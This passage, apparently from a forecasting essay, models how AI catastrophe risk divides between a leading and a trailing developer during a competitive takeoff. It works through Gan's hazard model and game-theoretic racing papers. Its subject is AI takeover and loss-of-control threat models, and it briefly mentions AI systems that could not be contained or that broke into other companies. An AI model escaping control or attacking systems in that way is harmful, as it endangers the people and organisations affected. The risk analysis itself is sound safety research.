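After projecting each developer's progress and choosing a closure rule, a forecaster can add up the hazards over the whole takeoff. Dividing the total between developers is harder than for a single date, because a system can cause the first catastrophe only if no other system has already caused one.

### The method with constant hazards

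Suppose the leader's hazard is 3 percent a month and the follower's is 1 percent, both last 18 months, and the two systems fail independently. The total hazard over the period is 0.04 × 18 = 0.72. The chance of no catastrophe is e^(−0.72), or 48.7 percent, so the total risk is 51.3 percent. The leader's hazard is always three times the follower's, so the leader accounts for three quarters of the total risk, or 38.5 percentage points, and the follower accounts for the other 12.8.

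Calculated separately, the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe is 41.7 percent and the follower's is 16.5 percent. These add up to 58.2 percent, almost 7 points above the combined risk, because cases in which both systems would have caused a catastrophe are counted twice.

Removing the leader's hazard lowers the total risk from 51.3 to 16.5 percent. This drop of 34.8 points is smaller than the 38.5 points that originate with the leader, because in some of those cases the follower would have caused a catastrophe later.

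Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients can die of several causes. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) explains that if more patients die early of something else, fewer die of cancer, even though the cancer is as dangerous as before. A common mistake is to treat patients who died of other causes as if they had left the study. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) examines how much this overstates the risk from each cause. With the correct method, the risks from the separate causes add up to the total risk.

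For hazards that change over time, each developer's part of the total is:

developer's part = ∫ λ(t) × e^(−Λ(t)) dt, from the start until the danger ends

Here λ(t) is the developer's own hazard at time t, and Λ(t) is the sum of all developers' hazards from the start up to t. The factor e^(−Λ(t)) is the chance that nobody has caused a catastrophe by then. In the example, the leader's 3 percent hazard adds 2.9 percentage points to the total risk in the first month but 1.5 in the last, because by the last month there is a 50 percent chance that a catastrophe has already happened.

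The division therefore depends on which system is dangerous first. Suppose the leader's hazard is 6 percent a month for the first nine months and then zero, while the follower's is zero at first and then 2 percent a month for the last nine. The total is still 51.3 percent, but the leader's part rises to 41.7 points and the follower's falls to 9.6. If the follower's dangerous months come first instead, the leader's part is only 34.8 points. Making the leader harmless lowers the total by 34.8 points in either order, so a leader can account for more of the risk by becoming dangerous earlier even though making it harmless would reduce the total by the same amount.

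### The hazards in Gan's model

Gan applies this formula to the two-country race described earlier, in which the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months and the follower starts six months behind. Each country's hazard is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the country's position on the capability index and S is its stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the state hazard, which comes from having a system of that capability in use and builds up with every month spent at that level. The second is the step hazard, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet and builds up with every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

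The distinction between state risks and step risks comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, since the danger grows with the time humanity is exposed to them, and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another of Gan's papers, credits a similar division to Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

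Safety knowledge lowers the hazard from both the leader and the follower. At the leader's normal rate of safety research, a year of learning cuts the hazard at any later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been, so the hazard halves about every eight months. Gan assumes that the follower learns half as fast. By month 18, a follower with the same capability level and speed as the leader would be more than twice as dangerous.

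Whether slowing down helps depends on this learning. Suppose the leader takes twice as long over every stretch of its takeoff, for a total of 36 months. If it reached each level with no more safety knowledge than before, its state hazard would double and its step hazard would stay the same, raising its catastrophe probability from 75 to 87.5 percent. With the extra learning in Gan's model, the probability would fall to about 43 percent.

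The starting figure of 75 percent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which calls its views on takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment highly uncertain and gives concrete numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation based on outside risk assessments lowers that chance to around 40 percent. Gan sets the speed of safety learning by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the chance by the same amount.

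Gan splits the leader's full-speed danger equally between state and step hazard. Three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months, so the leader's hazard rises steeply, from about 0.5 percent a month at the start of its takeoff to a level at the end that would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

The follower's hazard is zero until its own takeoff begins at about month six, and it is still only about 8 percent a month when the leader finishes.

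### What the leader's choices do to the division

The table gives Gan's results for several policies the leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing. In a full-speed race, the leader spends half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. The first four columns of figures use first-arrival closure, and the last two use independent closure. Both columns of shares are calculated from Gan's figures, and because of rounding, some parts add up to a point more or less than their total.

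| What the leader does | Total | From leader | From follower | Leader's share | Total, independent closure | Leader's share, independent closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67 | 13 | 84% | 99% | 68% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months, with safety research continuing | 29% | 19 | 10 | 66% | 94% | 20% |
| Raises safety research to 25%, at customers' expense | 57% | 41 | 16 | 72% | 99% | 41% |
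| Cuts capability research to 2.5% | 57% | 24 | 33 | 42% | 83% | 29% |
| Sets capability research at 5% and safety at 25% | 41% | 11 | 31 | 27% | 86% | 13% |
| Sets capability research at 0.85% and safety at 25% | 67% | 4 | 64 | 6% | 67% | 6% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 51% | 99% | 49% |

In the full-speed race, the leader dominates by origin, with 67 of the 80 points of risk. It also dominates by effect, though less strongly. The leader alone has a 25 percent chance of getting through safely, and both countries together have a 20 percent chance, so the follower must have an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe until the leader finishes. If the leader kept the same timetable but its system were harmless, the total risk would therefore fall from 80 to 20 percent. The drop is 60 points rather than 67 because, in 7 points' worth of the cases where the leader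 causes a catastrophe, the follower would otherwise have caused one before the leader finished.

Two policies have the same total risk, 57 percent, but divide it differently between leader and follower. Extra safety research makes the leader safer without delaying it, so most of the risk still comes from the leader. Cutting capability research lowers the leader's share much further, but it gives the follower time to reach more dangerous capability levels, and the follower's share more than doubles.

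Doing both lowers the total to 41 percent, of which 11 points come from the leader and 31 from the follower. With 5 percent of its computing power in capability research, the leader would take about 33 months to finish under Gan's equations. Cutting that share further, to 0.85 percent, raises the total back to 67 percent. The leader then takes almost four years and is nearly harmless, but the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. A forecast that included only the leader's risk would make this policy appear the safest in the table.

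Part of the increase in the follower's share would occur even if the follower became no more dangerous, because when the leader causes fewer catastrophes early on, the follower has more chances to cause the first one. In the full-speed race, this effect alone could raise the follower's part from 13 to 20 points. The rest of the rise, to 31 points, comes from the follower making more progress over the longer period.

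### Why slowing down late can backfire

The risk ceiling makes the leader slightly safer but gives the highest total in the table. Under this rule, the leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly hazard at the limit and moves the computing power this frees into safety research. Its hazard is low for most of the takeoff, so nearly all the delay comes near the end.

The follower has no ceiling and keeps racing. In the full-speed race, the leader's arrival ends the danger while the follower is still in the safer half of its takeoff. When the leader slows near the end, the follower has time to reach the second half, with much less safety knowledge than the leader had there. The follower then comes within a month and a half of catching up, compared with almost ten months in the full-speed race.

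Of the cases in the table, the ceiling case also has the widest gap between the risk that originates with the leader and the risk that a harmless leader would remove. About half of the 97 percent originates with the leader, but a harmless leader on the same slow timetable would lower the total by only about six points. The leader's own chance of getting through without a catastrophe is 35 percent and the combined chance is 3 percent, so the follower alone would cause a catastrophe about nine times in ten before the leader finished.

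A rule that lets the leader use only older models for its research has a similar but weaker effect. It lowers the leader's own probability to 68 percent but raises the total to 87 percent, of which 51 points come from the leader and 36 from the follower.

The 12-month pause at the start works much better because the leader stops at the beginning of its takeoff, where the follower can copy its way up to that point but not beyond it, and the follower's hazard is still zero. The follower catches up after 12 months. The leader then resumes with four times its starting computing power and finishes in about 11 months. The follower soon falls behind again because its own research is much slower.

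This contradicts the AI Futures Project's view of when to slow down. The project prefers limits on risk to fixed limits on research computing power, partly because fixed limits add most of their extra time while AI capability is still low. It would rather slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

Gan's result is a good argument against doing this under a rigid rule while a rival races, but a weaker one against the actual proposal. The ceiling in Gan's model never adjusts, whereas the AI Futures Project would set the limit at a level that keeps the leader ahead and relax it if the rival sped up. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research adds as much knowledge with a weak AI helping as with a strong one, which leaves out one of the main benefits of slowing down late. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that more time at lower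 capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

### What the closure rule changes

Under independent closure, the total risk in the full-speed race rises from 80 to 99 percent. The leader's part must remain 67 points, because the two rules differ only after the leader finishes, and its own hazard stops then under both. The follower's part rises from 13 to about 32 points, so the leader's share of the total falls from about 84 to about 68 percent.

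Most of the risk still comes from the leader's system, but making that system safer would hardly reduce the total. The combined chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 percent and the leader's own chance is 25 percent, so the follower's is about 4 percent. If the leader's system were harmless, the total risk would fall only from 99 to about 96 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the 96 percent estimate could be off by about two points either way.

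The closure rule also changes which policy looks best. The early pause has the lowest total risk in the table under first-arrival closure, at 29 percent, but its risk is 94 percent under independent closure, where the slowest policy is safest at 67 percent. The slowest policy's total is the same under both rules because the follower finishes at about the same time as the leader and has no dangerous months left.

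The harm from slowing down late also depends on first-arrival closure. Under independent closure, the ceiling and the full-speed race both give 99 percent. The follower goes through its entire takeoff in either case, so the leader's late arrival removes no protection. A policymaker who rejects risk ceilings because of the 97 percent figure assumes that the leader would have stopped the follower by finishing on time.

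### Safer followers

The assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader matters most when the follower goes through its whole takeoff. The table gives Gan's totals under independent closure for different assumptions about the follower's safety knowledge.

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
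|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months, with safety research continuing | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Sets capability research at 7.7% and safety at 25% | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In the last column, the follower keeps its own slow learning and adds half of whatever the leader learns. During a full-speed race, the follower's total rate equals the leader's normal rate, so the two right-hand columns match. When the leader pauses or spends more on safety, it learns faster than normal, so the follower does too.

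A safer follower lowers the total risk by only 5 percentage points in the race, but by 39 when the leader sets research at 7.7 percent. In the race, the leader alone causes a catastrophe three times in four, so making the follower safer can prevent few catastrophes. Safety work on either system therefore becomes more valuable here as the other developer gets safer.

Under first-arrival closure, the follower's safety matters much less in a full-speed race. Gan's equations imply that if the follower learned as fast as the leader, total risk would fall only from 80 to about 78 percent, because the leader finishes before the follower reaches its most dangerous months. Forecasters who accept first-arrival closure therefore have little reason to study the follower's safety practices as long as the leader races, but those who expect the follower to continue after the leader finishes have a strong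 reason to.

### Other hazard levels and a slower takeoff

Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent for the leader's risk at full speed. With the 25 percent figure, the total risk in a full-speed race is 28 percent under first-arrival closure. By the same arithmetic, the follower's probability of causing a catastrophe before the leader finishes is about 4 percent, so at least 24 of the 28 points must come from the leader. The leader's share is between about 85 and 90 percent, slightly higher than in the main case.

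A slower takeoff reduces the leader's share of the risk. If the leader's takeoff lasts 36 months and still carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk from leader and follower rises from 80 to 87 percent. The follower is still six months behind, but that is a smaller part of the longer takeoff, so the follower gets further through its own takeoff before the leader finishes. Its probability of causing a catastrophe by then rises from 20 to about 48 percent. Making the leader harmless would therefore lower the combined risk by only about 39 points, compared with 60 in the main case.

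Joint pauses also reduce risk less in the slower case. After both countries pause for three years, the total risk is 10.3 percent instead of 2.3 percent, and 8.9 percentage points come from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause, the total falls to 1.5 percent.

The speed of safety learning is probably the most uncertain input. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's model of competing companies, the full-speed risk is 75 percent. It falls to 63 percent if safety learning is 25 percent faster and to 32 percent if it is twice as fast, and it rises to 86 percent if learning is 25 percent slower.

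### How far to trust the results

The division between leader and follower comes from one economist's model with illustrative inputs. Gan used an AI system to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. A rough month-by-month calculation from the published equations reproduces the 67 and 13 points in the full-speed race. This makes a coding error there unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the equations describe the world.

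The leader's share of the risk depends most on the assumption that danger is concentrated at high capability. If danger were spread evenly over the capability index, with the other inputs unchanged, the leader's share in the full-speed race under first-arrival closure would fall from 84 percent to roughly 75 percent. The leader would still account for most of the risk because it covers the whole index, while the follower covers only about a third of it.

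Including only one follower is a bigger limitation. In Epoch's September table, six developers were roughly four to six months behind the leader. With four independent followers like Gan's, the full-speed race would have a total risk of about 90 percent under first-arrival closure, with only about 49 percentage points coming from the leader. With five, the leader would account for less than half of the total risk. A single rival that was level with the leader and equally careful would halve the leader's share, with each contributing 47 points to a total of 94 percent.

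Gan's follower also never changes its behaviour. It doesn't slow down when the leader does, become more careful after a near miss, or speed up when it sees a chance to win. If the leader's restraint persuaded the follower to slow down, the follower's share of the risk would be smaller than in the table. The growth of computing power is fixed too, although a country that fell behind might well build more data centres.

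Finally, the model treats the two countries' failures as independent. The 75 percent could instead reflect uncertainty about a problem that all developers share. In the extreme case, there is a 75 percent chance that alignment is too hard for anyone racing at full speed, and otherwise every developer avoids catastrophe. The total risk would then be 75 percent under either closure rule, and nearly all of it would come from the leader, which reaches each dangerous level first. If the leader arrived safely, the follower would be safe too. In Gan's version, the follower still causes a catastrophe in about 19 out of 20 cases where the leader arrives safely, which seems far too pessimistic if the developers use similar methods.

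The leader accounts for most of the risk in a full-speed race against one follower six months behind. This result seems fairly robust, since it holds under a much lower hazard level, independent closure and a more even spread of danger. The exact shares are less reliable, as is the ranking of policies, which changes with the closure rule. The gap between origin and effect exists for any inputs that give the follower a hazard of its own, and it grows with the time the follower has left to run.

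## Allowing for how competition changes developers' caution

In the calculations so far, each developer's hazard depends on its capability, speed and safety knowledge, and each rival adds to the total risk. But developers also decide how careful to be, and a company may take fewer precautions when its nearest rival is one month behind than when that rival is two years behind. A small spread can therefore raise the leader's own risk as well as add other systems that could fail.

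In the tight field from the opening example, five developers each have a 10 percent risk, and the total risk is 41 percent if they fail independently. If pressure from close rivals leads all five to skip some safety tests, and this raises each developer's risk to 15 percent, the total becomes 56 percent. A forecaster who took the 10 percent figure from a time when the leader was far ahead would then underestimate every developer's risk, including the leader's.

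*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They considered competitive dynamics, in which developers race and release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, one of the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. The study counted harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is a much lower bar than an AI takeover. These ratings suggest that the problem is serious, but they don't measure how much caution a developer gives up for each month of lead it loses. The available estimates of that tradeoff come from mathematical models.

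### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

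Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if the leader wins. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

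This continues until the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 40 percent risk of disaster. The general rule is:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the risk would be 80 percent. The leader's system causes every disaster in this case, so the leader dominates completely by origin. But calculating its risk requires knowing how close the follower is. If the follower dropped out, the leader would choose full safety and the risk would be zero.

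The table gives the average risk when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive. A higher µ means that capability matters more to the outcome of the race and skipping precautions matters less.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
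| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk falls as capability becomes more important, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting corners on safety. Risk rises with the number of teams, mainly because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. When capabilities are public and µ is no greater than enmity, the average risk is 1 − µ / (enmity × (n + 1)) for n teams. The average lead is µ / (n + 1), which shrinks as n grows and matches the earlier calculation for developers spread evenly below a ceiling.

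Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

Less enmity always makes the race safer. With two teams, a µ of 1 and public capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. At the lower enmity, the risk would be 56 percent if the teams knew only their own capabilities. Knowing each other's capabilities can therefore make rivals safer, although in this model the race is safest if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.

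### Luck and uncertainty about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here m measures how decisive a lead is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent when m is 1, and to 88 percent when m is 10. Cutting safety therefore improves a state's chances more when a lead is more decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races are usually more dangerous.

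They also find that learning about rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but cut their safety drastically if they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case of a decisive race, which helps explain why they are more pessimistic about information.

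A developer's caution therefore depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. Some American physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and remained worried until after the first test. The United States went ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. AI companies have a similar problem when rivals keep their best models in-house, so a leader that is six months ahead may behave as if it had no lead.

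### Followers that gamble

A clear lead can also make the race more dangerous if the follower is willing to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, use a powerful version it understands poorly, or use a weaker version it understands better. Whether a close race is safer depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the follower is.

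If hostility is only moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the risk is lower than if the two were level. But a hostile follower that is fairly capable may decide that it can win only by cutting corners, in which case the risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues add that such a follower may push the leader into taking greater risks.

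A simpler calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will win safely if the follower waits. If the follower cuts corners, it has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the leader wins in the other 70 percent of cases. Using the same values for success and disaster as before, at an enmity of 0.5 waiting is worth 0.5 to the follower and cutting corners is worth 0.45, so it waits. At an enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 and cutting corners is worth 0.24, so it cuts corners. If the follower were further behind and had only a 2 percent chance of winning, cutting corners would be worth less than 0.18, and it would wait even at an enmity of 0.8.

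The same lag can therefore affect followers differently. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapons project, while Russia might. Among AI developers, a company that can still earn good profits in third place has less reason to take risks than a government that expects to be dominated. The lags of four to six months in Epoch's September table may be short enough to tempt a hostile follower to cut corners, but nobody has measured which range of lags is dangerous.

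One possible remedy is to give the follower benefits that it would lose by racing. *The IAEA Solution* analyses agreements in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the agreement because they prefer it to a race.

### How the number of companies changes the pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams changes both the size of the lead and the pressure to cut corners. Gan removes the lead in his model by having all the competing companies start level. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hope to win, but a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of a large commercial prize.

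| Companies | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

For these figures, Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given pace, so the rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from the companies' decisions to go faster. Adding independent systems, as in the earlier calculations, would have a separate effect.

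Companies go faster for two reasons. First, each ignores most of the danger it creates. With three companies, each counts only a third of the hazard its research adds to the industry. Second, they are competing for a prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so every month of delay lowers its chance of winning.

Gan combines the two forces in a hurdle, the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay:

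hurdle = n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π

Here n is the number of companies, r is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ is the strength of the contest, which Gan sets at 0.075, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is one half with three companies. Three companies under a common rule would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25 percent, since delaying together gives nobody an advantage. A company acting alone needs a reduction of 0.75 percent because it counts only a third of the hazard, plus another 7.5 percent to make up for its worse odds in the contest, for a total of about 8.3 percent. The total is 5.0 percent with two companies and 10.6 percent with four.

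In Gan's model, the risk with three companies would fall from 75 to 12 percent if speed no longer affected who won the prize. If the contest remained but each company counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. With both changes, it would be 6 percent. Whichever change Gan makes first seems to produce most of the reduction, because the contest and the uncounted hazard make each other worse. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 percent when Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25 percent instead of 75.

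The 75 percent is Gan's assumption about a full-speed takeoff, not a prediction of the model. He also assumes that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the contest were half as strong, the risk with three companies would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, the companies would race at the maximum pace, and the risk would be 81 percent. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figures for two and four companies.

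### A fixed hazard for each company

In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at any given pace stays the same when a fourth company enters, so each of the other three becomes less dangerous. This helps separate the effect of competition from the effect of having more systems, but it is unrealistic for loss of control, because a company's system would not become easier to control when another company entered the market.

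Gan therefore also holds constant the hazard that each company produces at a given pace. A fourth company then adds a source of danger, but the companies no longer speed up, because the prize is a smaller part of what is at stake and a company no longer counts a smaller share of its own hazard when another joins. By his formula, the hurdle falls from 8.3 percent with three companies to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five.

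Total risk still rises with each added company, up to the five that Gan tests. With four companies, it must be between 75 percent, the total for three, and 84 percent, the total if all four moved at the pace that three would. Adding companies therefore raises total risk in both versions, but makes each company less careful in only one. A forecaster who adds a fourth developer as an independent source of risk should not automatically assume that the other three become more reckless.

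### Level rivals that cannot get ahead

In Gan's most surprising case, every company publishes its capability findings at once, so all the companies work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each company's research also moves everyone forward, so the danger it creates and the time it saves affect every company equally. Both reasons to race disappear, and the companies slow to the 69-month pace of the common rule, with a risk of about 6 percent.

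The companies in this case have the smallest possible spread in capabilities, yet they are very careful. A small spread therefore does not reduce caution by itself, but it does when a developer can gain an advantage by speeding up. If followers copied every advance within days, a leader would have little reason to take risks for a lead it could not keep.

However, real publication is slower and less complete. A company can keep a head start of a few months by delaying the release of its findings, and it can keep its most useful research private. Gan also leaves out the help that publication gives foreign rivals. The model covers loss of control, not the harm people might do with the published findings. Wider access could easily raise the risk of misuse by more than a slower race lowers it.

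### Slowing down alone

In Gan's model, if only one of three companies slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to slight restraint by one company by speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, firms split limited resources between speed and safety, and dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. But UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Rivals have no reason to respond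 to a promise they expect the firm to break.

In the same model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect achieving advanced AI to leave them worse off. A firm that stayed out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. Above the critical number, it also increases the danger, but below that number, it can make AI safer because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with very few developers.

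Safety improvements can also lose some of their benefit because developers respond by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states then use a powerful version they would otherwise have avoided. In Gan's model, only part of the benefit is lost. When safety learning is 25 percent faster, the risk is 63 percent if the companies keep the same pace, as the earlier figure assumed. If they can respond, they raise research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the risk is 66 percent.

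### When close rivals hold back

Rivals that can watch and respond to each other may both slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

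Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two levels:

lower level = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper level = (1 − g) × α

The lower level is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of advancing only as fast as safety allows. If the hazard is below it, the firms gain by racing, and restraint cannot last. The upper level is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, constant racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the two levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

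In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the levels are 0.5 and 1. With the hazard at 0.9 and the leader slightly ahead, whether the leader races depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. If it expects the follower to hold back, it slows to the speed of safety progress until the follower catches up, and both continue at that speed. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races at once, because slowing down until the follower catches up would earn it about 1.5 percent less.

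In this model, a leader can make restraint last by letting the follower catch up, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader stays safe by being far ahead. Letting the follower catch up works only if capability is not already too far beyond what is safe. If it is, waiting for safety to improve enough takes so long, and exposes the firms to so much danger, that a leader prefers to keep racing.

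Many supporters of a race to advanced AI assume that restraint is always a losing choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They object that racing may make sense against a rival certain to race, but that countries can influence each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range supports this objection, while their low-hazard case supports the advocates of racing, at least as a description of what profit-seeking firms would do.

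Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that can hide its work for three months can gain one and a half months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for hazards in the middle range, restraint can fail if rivals take too long to react. They suggest that external evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress before release. METR's examination of Anthropic was a step in this direction, although Anthropic's redactions limited what rivals could learn from it.

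### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 made pausing depend on whether the company held a significant lead. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning that a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Yet in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, although they were almost level.

The pauses can be consistent with the policy, since a company may pause even when its policy does not require it. But they count against the assumption that developers in a close race never slow down, though they are weaker evidence that developers would accept a long delay. At a rate of 14 index points a year, a complete halt of one month sets a developer back about 1.2 points. In September, that was enough to reverse the order of the top two developers, but not to put either behind the other six. Partial pauses probably set developers back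 less.

The most direct explanation is that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face changed the companies' estimate of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard can make restraint possible where only racing was stable before. A company also has a selfish reason to stop training a system it cannot contain, whatever its rivals are doing. If this explanation is right, caution may depend on recent accidents that are serious enough to notice but not catastrophic. A follower that has not had an accident of its own may not slow down.

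The companies may also have wanted to influence regulation. Another serious incident could bring much stricter rules, and a short voluntary pause might be a small sacrifice to avoid them. Or the companies may want rules that bind everyone, because, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests in a UChicago Harris article, common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh also note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

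Reputation could also encourage caution. If business customers avoid a developer whose systems have broken into other companies, that developer gains less of the market by releasing an unsafe model first. In Gan's terms, the contest then rewards speed less. This would restrain companies that sell to cautious customers more than it would restrain a developer that gives its model away or works mainly for a government.

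These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict a pause after a public incident. But a company that is worried about the danger should stay paused until it has fixed the problem, even if nobody is watching. One that is worried about regulation or reputation should care more about pauses that outsiders can see. We would learn more if a company slowed down for several months without having had an incident, while a rival continued.

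The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, does not require such a slowdown. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. In his model, even if the accord led three companies to raise their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

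Released models showed no slowdown by November. Since early September, the top score on the Epoch index had risen about three times as fast as its long-run trend. Companies may have trained some of these models before the calls for restraint, so the scores do not prove that the calls had no effect. But the scores are not yet a reason to forecast a slower race.

### Putting caution into the estimate

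A simple way to account for competition is to multiply each developer's hazard by a caution factor. The factor is 1 under the conditions for which the forecaster first estimated the hazard, and above 1 if competition has since made the developer less careful.

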